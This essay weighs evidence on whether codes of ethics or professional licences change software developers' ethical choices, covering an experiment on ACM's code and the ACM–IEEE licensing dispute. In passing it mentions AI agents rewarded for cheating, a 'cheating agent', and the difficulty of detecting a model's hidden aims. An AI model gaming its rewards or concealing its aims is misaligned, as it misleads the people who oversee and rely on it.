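A code without penalties could still work if it changed people's minds. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. 78 participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on ACM's code. They also saw a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

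Everyone then considered 11 situations and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers took seven situations from questions that developers had posted online and four from an earlier study of business students.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. The most worrying answers concerned software that cheats on a test, like Volkswagen's, which reduced a car's emissions only during inspections. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) and 21 of the 56 who did not (38%) were willing to build it.

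Knowing about the real Volkswagen scandal was more clearly associated with students' answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would build the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

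The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than its main result suggests. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had only about a one-in-six chance of producing a significant result if a code changed the choices of ten people in every hundred. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. The questionnaire was about an imaginary company, so nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the code, whereas doctors who break theirs can lose their licence.

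Other writers have overstated the finding. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* says it showed no effect on "practitioners' work practices", although the participants only reported what they would do. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it with several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect decisions. McNamara and colleagues cite more mixed evidence, including six earlier studies, mostly from business, that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

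No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger group. The closest later test is *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020), which followed five student projects whose developers had to use a step-by-step method for working through ethical problems. The developers showed more responsibility even though they had not chosen the method. Five projects without a comparison group are weak evidence, but the result fits the argument in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) that a code alone is not enough and developers need to deliberate about ethics as they work.

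### The argument for licences

A licence would add the penalty that the codes lack. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve the release of a high-risk AI system, the engineer with the cheating agent could refuse. Her manager could not simply ask a colleague to approve it instead, because the colleague would have the same duty and could also lose their licence. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. A licence might have given them a reason to do so and some protection. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) similarly criticises organisations for not giving developers the power to raise ethical concerns.

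One objection to examining AI engineers is that knowledge of AI changes too quickly. An engineer who passed a test on language models in 2022 would have learned little about supervising teams of agents. Examiners could concentrate on skills that last longer, such as keeping records, designing a fair test and knowing when to stop, and require regular retraining. Even so, some of the most important knowledge, such as how to reliably detect a model's hidden aims, doesn't exist yet and so can't be examined.

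Companies also often make the harmful decisions, since managers set release dates and decide how many people will work on safety. A licence helps when an engineer knows that something is wrong and needs the strength to refuse, but it helps less when nobody has noticed the problem. OpenAI accidentally rewarded its agents for cheating, so a duty to refuse harmful work would not have prevented it, although better training for engineers in how rewards go wrong might have. Licensing could make matters worse if a company found a junior engineer willing to sign off on the work and then blamed her for the result.

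The third objection is that a licence would also shut out people whose work would not be dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 50 of whom would do dangerous work, and an examination fails 80% of those 50 and 10% of the others. It would exclude 40 people who would do dangerous work and 95 who would not.

- It keeps out 40 dangerous applicants.
- It also keeps out 95 competent ones.
- The remaining 10 dangerous applicants now have a licence that makes them look safe.

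A licence would wrongly exclude some people, probably including self-taught programmers and people who can't afford months of preparation. Requiring one might still be worthwhile for people who approve an AI system that controls a power station, but not for people who build a program that recommends films. A licence for particular high-risk decisions is therefore much easier to defend than a licence for everyone who works on AI.

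### The dispute over licensing software engineers

American computing societies argued about most of this a quarter of a century ago. White and Simons (2002) write in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society worked together from 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession. U.S. states license engineers, and the two societies expected a state board to license software engineers eventually. The Texas board was seriously considering it by 1997 and began issuing licences in 1998. Meanwhile, the societies' joint committee was trying to define the body of knowledge for software engineers.

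ACM set up task forces on licensing and on safety-critical software, whose failure could kill someone. After reading their reports, its Council became concerned that helping Texas was becoming the joint committee's main purpose, and in 2000 ACM stopped helping to develop the Texas examination. The Council thought that ACM's involvement would look like an endorsement and would falsely reassure people that engineers knew how to ensure public safety. It also judged that deciding how and whom to license could do more harm than good.

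The IEEE Computer Society did not withdraw. Those who favoured continuing argued that Texas was going to license software engineers anyway, so experts could either help it do so sensibly or leave the job to officials. One participant thought these officials had begun by treating software as a branch of electrical engineering. Some also hoped that writing an examination would make the field mature by forcing engineers to agree on what everyone should know. ACM wanted that knowledge established before any licensing, if there was to be licensing at all. One disappointed reader of ACM's magazine replied that the point of a licence was accountability to the public, which should not have to wait.

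Later events did not settle the dispute. A national licensing examination in software engineering began in 2013 with the IEEE Computer Society's support, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the national council of engineering examiners dropped it after April 2019. Most software jobs in the United States did not require a licence, so few developers had any reason to take the exam. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether licensing improves software, because most developers were never licensed.

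ACM's warning about false reassurance applies at least as strongly to AI in 2026. Engineers can test a great deal, but they still lack good ways to show that an advanced agent will behave safely in untested conditions, and a certificate might lead people to believe otherwise. ACM underrated one advantage of the Computer Society's approach, which is that drafting a list of skills can expose gaps in a field's knowledge. The British consortium is taking a similar approach, starting with a framework and a voluntary register.

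A voluntary register could attract as few people as the American examination unless somebody requires registration. Customers are the most likely to do so. Buckley notes that most organisations running essential services such as water and energy buy their AI systems instead of building them, and BCS has recommended making professional registration a condition of all public sector technology jobs. If a water company accepted safety reports only from registered assessors, assessors would have a good reason to join the register and a stronger reason to avoid being struck off.
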